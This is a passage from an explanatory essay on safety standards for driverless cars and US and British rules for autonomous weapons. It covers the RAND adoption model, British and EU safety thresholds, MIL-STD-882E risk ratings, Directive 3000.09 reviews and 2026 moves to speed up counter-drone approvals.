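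Other industries have had similar rules for a long time. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists one called GAMAB, short for a French phrase meaning "generally at least as good as". For cars, supporters point to human error, which Britain's government counts as a contributing factor in 88 per cent of the collisions recorded there in 2020. Replacing human drivers would eliminate drunk driving and texting at the wheel, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent 88 per cent of collisions, because automated cars can make mistakes that no human would, as Uber's did in Tempe.

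### The RAND model

The fullest case for this view is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. It compares letting consumers buy driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

The model calculates each year's deaths as the miles that people drive times the human death rate, plus the miles that driverless cars cover times their death rate. If driverless cars cover half of all miles and are 90 per cent safer, deaths fall by 45 per cent. If they are only 10 per cent safer, deaths fall by 5 per cent. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs the user has to supply, including how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, whether older cars can be upgraded, how much extra travel the cars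 cause and how much safer ordinary cars become.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of these assumptions. Over about 15 years, the permissive policy saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over about 30 years, it saved more lives in all 500.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and by 2060 they cover 80 per cent of all miles. In the other, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, and sales begin in 2040. Buyers adopt these cars faster, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years instead of 40. The early launch saves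 1.1 million lives by 2070, and the late one saves 580,000.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the figure for those lives comes from. Suppose 40,000 Americans a year would die in crashes without driverless cars, and the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to the same 80 per cent.

| Launch | Safety compared with human drivers | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 per cent better, rising to 90 per cent by 2035 | 840,000 |
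| 2020 | 10 per cent better, with no improvement | 96,000 |
| 2040 | 90 per cent better | 432,000 |

These totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the early launch still saves about twice as many lives as the late one. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035. Nearly all the rest are saved by cars that are already 90 per cent safer and have had a long head start in replacing ordinary ones. The cars' initial 10 per cent advantage contributes very little, and if they never improve on it, waiting saves more than four times as many lives. To match the late launch, the early cars would have to average 45 per cent safer than human drivers over all the miles they cover.

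The argument depends on how quickly the cars improve with use, which Kalra and Groves did not try to predict. They expected improvement because the software learns from varied roads and weather, and a large fleet encounters more of both than a few test cars with safety drivers. In an interview reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compared the cars to teenagers, whom society licenses at a fairly low standard because they have to be on the road to become good drivers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because all the cars in a fleet share the same software errors.

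Commercial incentives are another reason to doubt the RAND result. A company that already has permission to sell its cars may spend less on making them safer, while one that must reach 90 per cent before it can sell any has a strong incentive to improve them quickly. The best reply is that regulators can license cars early and then raise the safety standard, but if they don't, the RAND result is a poor guide to policy.

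Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, which went through peer review.

### Which human driver?

RAND compared its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a stricter standard, which is to compare the cars only with unimpaired drivers. Britain has adopted a version of that stricter standard.

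Before reporting in 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, considered three safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. Fault is an odd standard here, since a car could never be to blame for a crash and still do little to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

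Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles meant to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A second aim is that road safety in Great Britain should be better with the cars than it would otherwise be.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes that driverless cars should match careful and competent drivers, and rejects a higher standard. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that the new UN regulation also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, and that asking for more would delay the cars and their benefits. It also rejects a numerical target, because small British trials cannot produce enough data to show whether a car has met one.

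The department proposes to judge behaviour instead. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and it expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, modelled on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

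This is sensible up to a point, but it relies on an assumption from the human driving test. An examiner can infer a good deal from forty minutes with a learner, because someone who notices a cyclist at noon will nearly always recognise one at dusk. That inference is much less reliable for learned software. The department does plan yearly monitoring, which would catch some failures after launch.

### The German and European texts

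The phrase "positive balance of risks" comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Engineers have since turned it into "positive risk balance", the criterion that an automated system should cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces.

The commission requires more than beating human drivers. Under its second rule, licensing is justifiable only if the cars cause less harm than human driving. The third rule adds that unavoidable residual risks need not stop a launch if the balance is "fundamentally positive". But the fifth requires the technology to prevent accidents wherever this is practically possible. A maker whose cars beat human drivers but lack a cheap sensor that would save more people would satisfy the second rule and break the fifth. The commission also put protecting individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", which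 matters when average safety improves but some people face greater risk.

The German transport ministry's summary, as published by the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, goes further and calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The report says only that introducing it "may be" ethically mandated, and it rejects the idea that greater safety alone could justify forcing people to use it.

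EU Regulation 2022/1426 is the only one of these texts that gives a number. According to a footnote in the EUR-Lex version, makers "could" consider an indicative figure of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. They may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change the footnote.

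The footnote's figure doesn't quite match the main text, under which makers should consider, where data exist, how "competently and carefully driven" vehicles perform. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, concedes in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregate crash data and takes no account of careful drivers, and suggests that makers tighten their criteria over time. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds a wider gap, because the regulation doesn't make clear how makers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

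### Deaths per mile and deaths per hour

American statistics are in deaths per mile and the EU figure is in deaths per hour, so comparing them requires assuming an average speed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At an average of 30 mph, 100 million miles take 3.33 million hours, which makes the rate about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours. The EU figure is about a third of that. Some of the gap reflects Europe's safer roads.

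No official death rate exists for a sober and attentive driver, or for a careful and competent one, so the table below is based on two assumptions. The first is that impaired, distracted and reckless drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles and account for 40 per cent of the deaths, which leaves the remaining drivers with a rate of 0.73. The second is that the careful and competent driver's rate is half the average.

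| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10 million hours at 30 mph | Yearly deaths if all US driving matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2025 | 1.10 | 3.3 | 36,600 |
| 10 per cent better than average | 0.99 | 3.0 | 33,000 |
| Sober and attentive driver (assumed) | 0.73 | 2.2 | 24,400 |
| Careful and competent driver (assumed) | 0.55 | 1.7 | 18,300 |
| EU indicative figure | 0.33 | 1.0 | 11,100 |
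| 90 per cent better than average | 0.11 | 0.3 | 3,700 |

On these assumptions, a car that meets RAND's permissive policy is about a third more dangerous than a sober and attentive driver. Such a driver would take on extra risk by switching to it, even though the country as a whole would be safer.

When a safety limit is set per hour, the death rate it allows per mile depends on the vehicle's speed. A limit of one death in 10 million hours allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles for a shuttle averaging 15 mph, but only 0.17 for a lorry averaging 60 mph, so the lorry has to be four times as safe per mile. National averages are also misleading because they mix motorways, country lanes and city streets. *Positive Trust Balance* recommends comparing a car with human drivers in its own operational design domain. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*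 (2024) doubts that national collision statistics alone could ever establish a positive risk balance before launch.

The average human driver's safety also changes over time. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, puts the US traffic death rate 10.4 per cent below its 2024 level. A car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver in 2024 and had not improved since would now be no safer than average.

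### Other ways to save lives

RAND compared launching early with launching late, but a government with money and political capital to spend has other choices. *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, driver assistance that leaves a person in charge. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018), another RAND study, puts "doubling down" on proven measures first in a plan to end road deaths by 2050. These measures include law enforcement and road layouts that keep traffic streams from conflicting. The plan also calls for lower speeds where the danger is greatest.

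The potential gains from driverless cars are large. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, but driverless cars covered far too few miles to explain the fall. By comparison, driverless cars that were 10 per cent safer than human drivers and covered 5 per cent of all miles would save about 180 people a year.

Supporters can fairly answer that a country can both lower speed limits and license driverless cars, and that the RAND model already lets users assume that ordinary cars become safer. But every safety improvement in ordinary cars reduces the benefit of replacing them, and therefore the harm of waiting. Britain's second statutory aim accounts for this well because it is based on comparing road safety with what it would otherwise have been.

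That aim also takes account of extra travel, which a rate per mile leaves out. If driverless cars lead people to travel 15 per cent more miles by making travel easier, and the death rate per mile falls by 10 per cent, total deaths rise by 3.5 per cent.

### The risk of a backlash

A terrible early crash could turn the public against the whole technology. Groves told the interviewer that the technology might end up "on ice for 20 years", and Kalra thought such a halt could cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, a more moderate position than people usually attribute to the study.

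Suppose, in the simplified model, that the cars launch in 2020, a crash in 2025 leads governments to ban them until 2045, and buyers then adopt nearly perfect cars as quickly as they would have after a late launch. The cars would save about 300,000 lives by 2070, fewer than the 432,000 saved by waiting until 2040. Launching early is still expected to save more lives unless the chance of such a ban exceeds about three in four. Fear of a backlash is therefore not enough to justify waiting for near-perfection, provided the cars improve as RAND assumed.

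The need for public trust is an argument for a modest delay. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) responds to the objection that scrutiny leads to more deaths by arguing that the cars need public trust to deliver any benefit, and that acceptable behaviour is critical to earning it. In the simplified model, delaying the early launch by one year leads to about 29,000 more deaths by 2070, while a twenty-year ban leads to about 540,000 more. A year spent on better evidence would save lives overall if it cut the chance of a ban by more than about five percentage points, but nobody has measured how much a year would reduce that chance.

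## The view that existing law, testing and command judgment suffice for weapons

Supporters of an early launch for driverless cars compare the cars with human drivers, and the United States similarly argues that a more precise weapon can spare civilians. Its main argument is that armed forces already have the rules they need for deciding when a weapon is fit for use. The law of war applies to every weapon, whether a soldier or a computer chooses the target. Commanders stay responsible for the attacks they order, and the armed forces test and review a weapon before they use it. On this view, states need to apply these rules carefully to autonomous weapons but don't need a new treaty. Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea take broadly the same position, and in 2023 they joined the United States in proposing draft articles based on it at the UN talks in Geneva.

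### The commander's duty

Under the law of war, attackers may aim only at enemy fighters and military objects. They must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* explains that these rules bind people, not weapons. The officer who launches a weapon must therefore judge beforehand whether it would be lawful to attack each target she can expect it to attack, and the weapon doesn't have to make that judgment itself.

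A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. An officer who wants to use one against rocket launchers in a valley has to consider how many civilian vehicles use the valley, how often the munition mistakes one for a launcher, and how long it will search. She might lawfully launch it over empty farmland at night but not over a market road at noon. Navies have made decisions like this since the Second World War, when they began to use homing torpedoes, which steer towards a ship's noise after launch. The argument works only if she can predict what the munition will do, so supporters of this view emphasise testing.

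In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a Pentagon official likewise said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The claim about precision rests partly on geometry. The area within 5 metres of an aim point is a hundredth of the area within 50 metres, so a weapon that lands that close can do its job with fewer and smaller warheads. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also cited munitions that can disarm themselves if they find no target, and automatic rocket defences that can give soldiers time to find out who is firing before they shoot back.

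Precise weapons do not help an attacker who has chosen the wrong target. According to NOTUS, the American strike on the school in Minab hit a building that US data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. Automation might help prevent such mistakes. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV mentions experts who want software to check targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

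### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further, arguing in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure running towards a checkpoint has a second or two to decide whether to fire, and he may die if he waits. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until it confirms that the person is a threat, even if that sometimes means losing the robot. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge.

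Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to report mistreating civilians. He also pointed out that people under stress discard information that contradicts what they expect. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending, as an attacker would.

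Ronald Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor", which would block an attack unless it satisfied rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. He presented this as a hypothesis for research, and he later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until someone showed that the weapons could do better than soldiers.

Much of the benefit comes from taking the soldier out of danger, which a remotely piloted drone also does. Arkin's argument therefore favours autonomy mainly where a distant operator can't do the job, such as when the enemy is jamming the radio link. It also works only if waiting helps, and a robot that cannot distinguish a shovel from a rifle may be no surer after another ten seconds of watching. Someone still has to decide how sure the robot must be before it fires, and an army that is short of robots, or is using them to protect its own troops, may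 well program them to fire sooner.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

An officer can predict how a weapon will behave only if engineers have found its hazards and told her about them. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's method for finding and rating hazards, engineers record every hazard in a tracking system, rate the severity and probability of the mishap it could lead to, reduce the risk, check that their measures work, and have the proper official accept the remaining risk.

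The standard has four severity categories, each with criteria for injury, environmental damage and money:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone at least one day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
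- Negligible: anything less.

Probability has five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for a hazard that no longer exists. Engineers may not rate a hazard as Eliminated on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment alone. The matrix below combines severity and probability into a level of risk. The numbers come from an example in the standard's appendix, and a weapons programme may define its levels differently if it records the definitions and gets approval.

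| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

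A single death puts a mishap in the top severity category, so a mistake that kills thirty people gets the same severity as a mistake that kills one, or as the loss of a $10 million aircraft with nobody aboard. The matrix rates every deadly hazard at least Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

### A loitering munition and a civilian lorry

Suppose the munition from the valley carries one camera, and its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000, perhaps a lorry loaded with pipes, for a rocket launcher. On a typical flight, the munition passes over 20 civilian vehicles, so the chance it attacks one of them is 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. The munition flies only once, so that is also the chance over its life. A death is Catastrophic and 1 in 500 is Occasional, so the risk is High. If the army uses 2,000 of these munitions, it should expect them to strike about four civilian vehicles.

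The standard ranks ways of reducing a risk, starting with choosing a design that lacks the hazard. A munition that homes in only on military radar signals would ignore a lorry, but it would also miss a launcher that gave off no signal. If no such design is feasible, engineers can change the existing one, for example by adding a heat sensor that must agree with the camera. Safety devices, such as a mechanism for aborting the dive, rank next, followed by warnings to the operator and then procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill.

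The heat sensor in this example cuts the error rate to one vehicle in 100,000.

| Version and setting | Errors per civilian vehicle | Vehicles passed | Chance per flight | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, quiet valley | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 | Occasional | High |
| Camera and heat sensor, quiet valley | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Camera and heat sensor, busy road | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 1 in 500 | Occasional | High |
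| To reach Medium in the quiet valley | Less than 1 in 20 million | 20 | Less than 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

The same munition with two sensors has a Serious risk in the valley and a High risk over a busy road. Only a rule about where to launch it keeps the risk at the lower level, and such a rule is a procedure, the weakest kind of measure in the standard's ranking. Even the engineering therefore depends a good deal on command judgment.

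### How much the software controls

Engineers can use the record of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail, but they have no such record for a new piece of software. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has.

| Software control category | What the software does | Work required if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
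| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nobody and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, but independent safeguards have time to step in | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | The same, without the analysis of code |
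| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety information but requires no action from them to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor supplies safety information | None |

"Autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09. Software that ignites a rocket motor could be in the top category even if it chooses no targets. The munition belongs in that category if nobody can call it off. A reliable way to abort the dive would move it to the second category, but the required work would stay the same. The engineers could leave out the code analysis only if an operator had to confirm each attack and independent backups were in place.

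Reading a neural network's code reveals little about which lorries a munition will misclassify as launchers, so most of the confidence in the weapon has to come from testing. A programme can also leave the required work undone, but for the top grade of software it must then record a High risk, and its manager decides whether to pay for the work or ask someone to accept the risk.

### Who accepts the risk

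MIL-STD-882E relies on other Pentagon instructions to name the people who accept each level of risk. An Air Force briefing on the previous version of the standard, published by the defence industry association NDIA (2005), shows the pattern. A service's chief procurement official accepts High risks, an executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the manager of the individual programme accepts Medium ones. In the Navy, an assistant secretary accepts High risks, according to *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007).

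The heat sensor would therefore lower the rank of the person who has to sign. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the units that will use the munition must also agree. Those units may be eager to have it, and the procedure gives no comparable role to anyone representing the drivers in the valley.

*Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that a September 2023 amendment added civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions, and to its examples of requirements that programmes should identify. The amendment followed a Pentagon plan that called for features such as a way to abort after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. The changes Hales lists do not alter the definition of a mishap, so a strike in which a commander knowingly accepts ten civilian deaths counts as civilian harm but not as a mishap.

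The standard may change again. DeLuca and Vega of the Pentagon's engineering office reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in it by October 2024, though nobody had yet decided to issue a new revision. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard offers little guidance on matching safety measures to levels of risk, and suggests borrowing from the car industry's ISO 26262.

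### Directive 3000.09

MIL-STD-882E applies to every American military system, from lorries to missiles. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Their design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. An officer who knows the area, the munition and the time limit before deciding to launch may have exercised enough judgment.

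The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For the munition, testers might hide launchers under tarpaulins, disguise lorries as launchers and jam the radio link. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

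Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require trained operators, a full legal review, evidence from realistic tests and a system for monitoring the weapon in use. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

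If engineers retrain the munition to recognise a new type of launcher, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work and examine any new operating state. The munition needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, a person must also review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software.

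The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend remotely piloted or autonomous craft
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as radio jamming

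The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so they apply to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles but not to a robot sentry that fires at people. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the programme must record why it considers the weapon exempt. The loitering munition would need the full senior review.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The programme must still test the weapon and review its legality, as the directive requires elsewhere, but senior officials no longer check that it has done so.

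The directive gives no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It instructs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and test plans need only reach "a sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of a mistake. A reader can't tell from the directive whether a munition that attacks a civilian vehicle once in 5,000 flights would pass.

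### Weapons reviews and Britain's rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it at a military target or confine its effects. The loitering munition would probably pass, because an officer can confine it to places with few civilians. The lawyers might attach conditions, such as a ban on using it over towns. A review therefore establishes that a weapon has some lawful use, but commanders must still decide whether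 each attack is lawful.

Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell can rely on measurements of its blast and accuracy. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how often it picks the wrong target where the army will use it, so the legal review can be no better than the tests. Article 36 prescribes no procedure and doesn't require states to publish their findings. Only a minority of states have disclosed that they conduct such reviews.

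Britain has joined the Protocol and reviews its weapons under Article 36. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a policy for all military uses of AI from planning to disposal. It applies five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards.

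JSP 936 is wider than Directive 3000.09 because it also covers software that only advises people. The directive deals with weapon systems, and Tan finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Britain's ministry promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but this central phrase is no more exact than the American one.

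### The push for speed in 2026

According to the White House memorandum, earlier administrations slowed the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum requires an update to Directive 3000.09 that respects the chain of command, but the deadline passed on 3 September 2026, apparently without a new version. It also orders defence and intelligence officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI. It defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not safety, which those four properties do not guarantee.

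In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, expressed concern about a rapid update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego's office (2026) published some of his questions, including one about how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might hit them, but those reasons are weaker when its mistakes fall on people in another country.

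Also in June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier without announcing it. According to the report on NDTV, a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a person initiates them. It says the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon, but it shows that military planners think they may have to give up human approval of each attack.

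The change with the most immediate effect is a memorandum on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov reports that it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and they can give interim approval when tests indicate "low or manageable risk". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop) describes a new version of 5 November, which tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

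Delay is a risk for weapons, as it is for driverless cars. Suppose a base waits eight weeks for a review of a counter-drone gun. If the chance of a deadly attack that the gun would have stopped is 1 in 500 each week, the wait adds a risk of about 1.6 per cent. If the review lowers the gun's chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and the two events would kill similar numbers of people, the review is worth the wait. If attacks are twice as likely, the wait adds a risk of about 3.2 per cent, more than the review removes, and the base should use the gun at once.

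To do this calculation, a commander needs an estimate of what the review would find, which she doesn't have before the review. "Manageable" is also not a risk level in MIL-STD-882E. A gun that could bring down a friendly aircraft can't rate Low in the standard's matrix, so the gun's interim approval would probably depend on the undefined word "manageable".

The Pentagon's press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum does not change the rules on using such weapons or permit compromises to public safety. The memorandum's effect is still considerable, because an autonomous gun that defends a base under supervision can already be exempt from the directive's senior review, and the memorandum speeds up the checks that remain. *Hegseth issues new directive to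 hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a joint task force will also keep a store of hazard assessments and safety measures for all the services. This should save much duplicated work, but a mistake in one assessment could now spread to every base that relies on it.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes Pentagon planners as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. Combat is the most realistic test available, but faulty weapons can injure or kill people during it.

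### Undefined words, secret reviews and exempt weapons

Critics most often object that nobody has defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants one rule for every weapon, since a sailor has seconds to react to a missile and an officer hunting rocket launchers may have an hour. But it doesn't explain why the Pentagon can't publish a standard for each type of weapon, such as limits on how long a loitering munition may search and over how large an area.

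Officials have made the phrase harder to interpret. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so keeping a person in the loop is at most current practice, not a requirement. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it also leaves the phrase undefined.

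Outsiders also cannot see how the process works. When reporters asked about the senior reviews, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which vehicles a munition ignores would make his launchers look like them. But knowing how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver would help him little, and it would show the public whether the reviews ever stop a weapon. The Senate bill would partly remedy this by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

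The exemptions can cover dangerous weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, defensive systems of the kind the directive now exempts, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. Defenders of the exemption reply that a person can't approve every shot against a salvo of missiles, that the targets are machines, and that navies have decades of experience with defensive guns. These are good reasons to permit the weapons, but they don't rule out a review by three officials in peacetime.

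The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for the individual tanks. If they may, they select targets much as an autonomous weapon does, but without the senior review. A clearer definition could settle this, for example by requiring the drones to ask an operator for new instructions once the formation breaks up.

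Evidence that programmes follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets of responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The tenets are guidance from a 2021 memo, whereas Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring compulsory for the weapons it covers. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had authority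 to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

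## The view that autonomous weapons need binding limits

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits how armies use the rest. They reject the American view that each state can apply the existing law of war to these weapons by itself. The Red Cross wants a treaty because commanders often can't foresee whom or what such a weapon will attack. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and think it wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Others, including Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, object only that the technology isn't reliable enough yet, so they could drop their objection if it improves.

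### The Red Cross proposal

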